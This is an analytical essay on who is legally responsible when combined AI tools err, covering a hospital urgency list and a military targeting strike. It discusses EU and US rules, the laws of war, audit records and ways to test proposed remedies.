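The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. Deployers must follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, and, as Singhal notes, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it.

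The Act also partly covers the connections between tools. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for some free and open-source components. A hospital that connects four vendors' tools and runs the resulting urgency list under its own name could become the list's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the hospital might object that its ranker is a fixed formula, but the formula has no purpose without the AI tools that feed it.

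Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could apply to a summariser in a hospital but not to the same model inside a targeting platform.

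The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is about compensation. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive deals with joined products in some detail:

- The maker of the whole product is liable if the product is defective. The maker of a component is liable too if the component caused the defect and was integrated under the control of the product's maker.
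- Each liable company owes the full amount, so the injured person can claim from any one of them and leave the companies to settle their shares.
- A component's maker escapes liability if the fault lay in the design of the whole product or in the instructions of the company that built it.
- Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use together with the one in question.
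- A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.
- A company's liability to the injured person does not shrink because somebody else's act also contributed to the harm.

The last rule works against the moral crumple zone, since a vendor cannot reduce what it owes a patient by showing that the doctor should have noticed the error. Under the rule about design, the image reader's vendor could argue that 67% was a reasonable estimate for bed 12 and that the fault lay in how somebody joined the tools. If the hospital joined them, it may count as the manufacturer, because the directive covers those who develop a product for their own use. It is less clear whether a public hospital puts such a product into service commercially, as the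 directive requires. Tools that were on the market earlier remain under the old rules, so for some years one urgency list could contain products under both regimes.

### American rules on clinical software

In the United States, the main question is whether software needs oversight as a medical device. Congress exempted some clinical decision software in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued revised guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. In the revised guidance, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other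 conditions.

The image reader clearly falls outside the exemption, while a program that only matches a patient's record to published guidelines might qualify. An urgency list would have trouble meeting the last condition if it didn't show the evidence behind each patient's place. For the doctor to independently review the basis for bed 12's place, the list would have to show the conflicting results, their times, and that the note repeated the X-ray reading. Even then, the doctor would need more than a minute. The exemption therefore depends on the kind of checking that the experiments suggest people do badly.

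The guidance also does not establish who must pay damages. American patients usually sue under state malpractice or product liability laws, which vary, and a vendor's compliance with federal guidance does not settle whether a doctor acted carelessly.

### The duty to verify a target

The central rule in war is the duty to take feasible precautions, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains this rule, in Article 57, but Orenstein regards the rule as binding custom. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so a crew facing a missile has a lighter duty than planners choosing a building weeks ahead. Orenstein argues that the duty requires at least reasonably current data. He finds it hard to reconcile the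 Minab strike with that standard, because the target could not move and unclassified satellite images showed what it had become.

Marta Bo, a legal researcher, applies the duty to software settings in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Targeting platforms let planners choose which data the platforms use and can flag old information. Bo argues that failing to configure a platform for recent data would in itself violate the duty, though she thinks AI was probably not the main cause of the error at Minab. For joined systems in general, her argument makes the people who set up the connections legally relevant, as well as those who approve the strike.

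Lawyers disagree about criminal responsibility. Orenstein says that a war crime under the International Criminal Court's treaty requires intent and knowledge, so a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard. Bo thinks the failure to verify was so obvious that it would be hard to argue that planners did not at least accept the risk. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, also argues that recklessness may be criminal. A UN fact-finding commission has concluded that the United States committed war crimes, though Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the commission could have argued this more convincingly.

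Orenstein considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because it requires only that somebody knew, or should have known, of a duty and neglected it. By his account, this law applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who left a record uncorrected or a contractor who designed a display. He also wrote in March that senior commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible without evidence that someone had specifically warned them. Four months later, CNN reported that officers had seen alerts about the age of the intelligence. Such an alert is less specific than a warning that the building was a school, but it makes it harder to say that nobody in charge had reason to check.

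Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, says an inquiry should establish, among other things, whether those who decided on the attack received all the relevant information, including any doubts about the building. The law judges them on the information available at the time. A combined picture that omits doubts could therefore leave a commander less culpable and civilians in more danger. Woodcock and Dorsey add that if very fast targeting becomes normal, courts and armed forces may come to regard hasty checks as reasonable. They conclude that AI makes responsibility harder to attribute but does not remove it.

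### Would a single agent be easier to hold to account?

If the hospital replaced its four tools with one general agent, there would be fewer handoffs between tools where fault could be disputed. This would make it easier for an injured patient to seek compensation, because it would be clearer which company to sue, and that company could not blame another vendor's summariser for dropping the time.

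Using a single agent helps less with finding the cause of an error. With separate tools, an investigator can trace the error through the stored outputs, but an agent may do every step inside one model. The agent can write an explanation of its decision, but that explanation is another output of the same model and may not describe what produced the answer. A company can still log part of the agent's work by recording its calls to other programs. Separate tools lose much of their advantage in tracing errors if a language model coordinates them.

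Singhal doubts that a single model is a single author. Its judgement comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drafted its principles and set its safety thresholds. Their contributions are harder to see because they are merged in one set of weights. When the model fails, people tend to say that it "went rogue". Singhal calls this the mirror image of Elish's crumple zone, since blaming the machine protects the people behind it. So with a single supplier, a court has a defendant but still has to work out which of the supplier's decisions caused the harm.

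### Records, an owner and visible disagreement

A doctor can use provenance records before a decision, and an investigator can use them afterwards. The case for investigators is much stronger, because without a record of what each tool produced, nobody can tell whether one tool's result was wrong or the results were combined wrongly. Bo suggests decision logs, including audit trails built on blockchains. These would make a record harder to alter later but would not correct an entry that was false to begin with. People in a hurry can also ignore a warning, as officers reportedly did before the Minab strike. Recording the age of each result would therefore protect more people if a result past a certain age could not affect the list or support a strike until a named person had renewed it.

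A named owner of the whole system would be responsible for how the tools interact. The experiment with a safety lead supports the idea, though its coders were AI agents. In a hospital, the owner would test the list after each upgrade, examine cases where the tools conflict, and have the authority to switch off the list without asking the vendors. But an owner who cannot see inside the vendors' tools, has no budget for testing and may not stop the system would just be a new crumple zone, a convenient person to dismiss when something goes wrong. A hospital can judge whether the owner has real authority by checking whether they have ever delayed an upgrade.

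*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no benefit from just displaying disagreement, so a right to see the disagreement behind a smoothed score probably has to come with a rule for acting on it. For example, the system could withhold the combined score and request a new X-ray if the image reader and the laboratory score differ by more than 40 points. The extra work depends on how often the tools conflict. If a department sees 200 patients a day, a 5% conflict rate means ten more X-rays a day. A 30% rate means 60, and staff will soon look for a way round the rule.

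Another approach is to withhold the AI's advice until doctors have decided. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. In the aircraft experiments, people recorded their own answer first but could then abandon it. Under independent combination, the first answer would still count, so the doctor could not drop it after seeing the AI's advice. But the doctor would have to assess every patient without help, which would remove most of the time saved. This may be worth doing only when a mistake is both likely and serious.

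### What would show that these remedies work

A fair experiment would give doctors an urgency list in three versions. One would show only the score, another would add each tool's output with its time and origin, and the last would also withhold the score when the tools conflict. Researchers would plant known errors, including missing alarms, old results and copied notes. They would record how many errors the doctors caught, how many correct results they overruled, and how long each decision took. The doctors should face their usual number of patients, because almost any display would seem to work well if they had ten minutes to study it.

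The errors should also be rare. Suppose one result in 50 is wrong, and doctors catch 40% of the errors with one version and 60% with another. Detecting that difference would take about 97 planted errors, or nearly 5,000 decisions, for each version. Differences between doctors would raise both numbers. Dratsch and colleagues needed far fewer readings because they made so many of the suggestions wrong, but the high error rate may have changed how the radiologists treated the advice.

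A hospital could test accountability with a drill. Someone would secretly introduce a fault into a copy of the system, such as making a summariser drop times, and show an investigator only the resulting mistake. The investigator would have one day to find the faulty tool or connection between tools and name the person with the authority to repair it. Repeating the drill with 30 different faults, in hospitals with and without full records and a named owner, would show whether those measures help. The hospital could also review its reports on real incidents. If most end with advice to the last doctor to be more careful, and few lead to changes in the tools or how they are connected, the doctor is still taking the blame for the system's failures.
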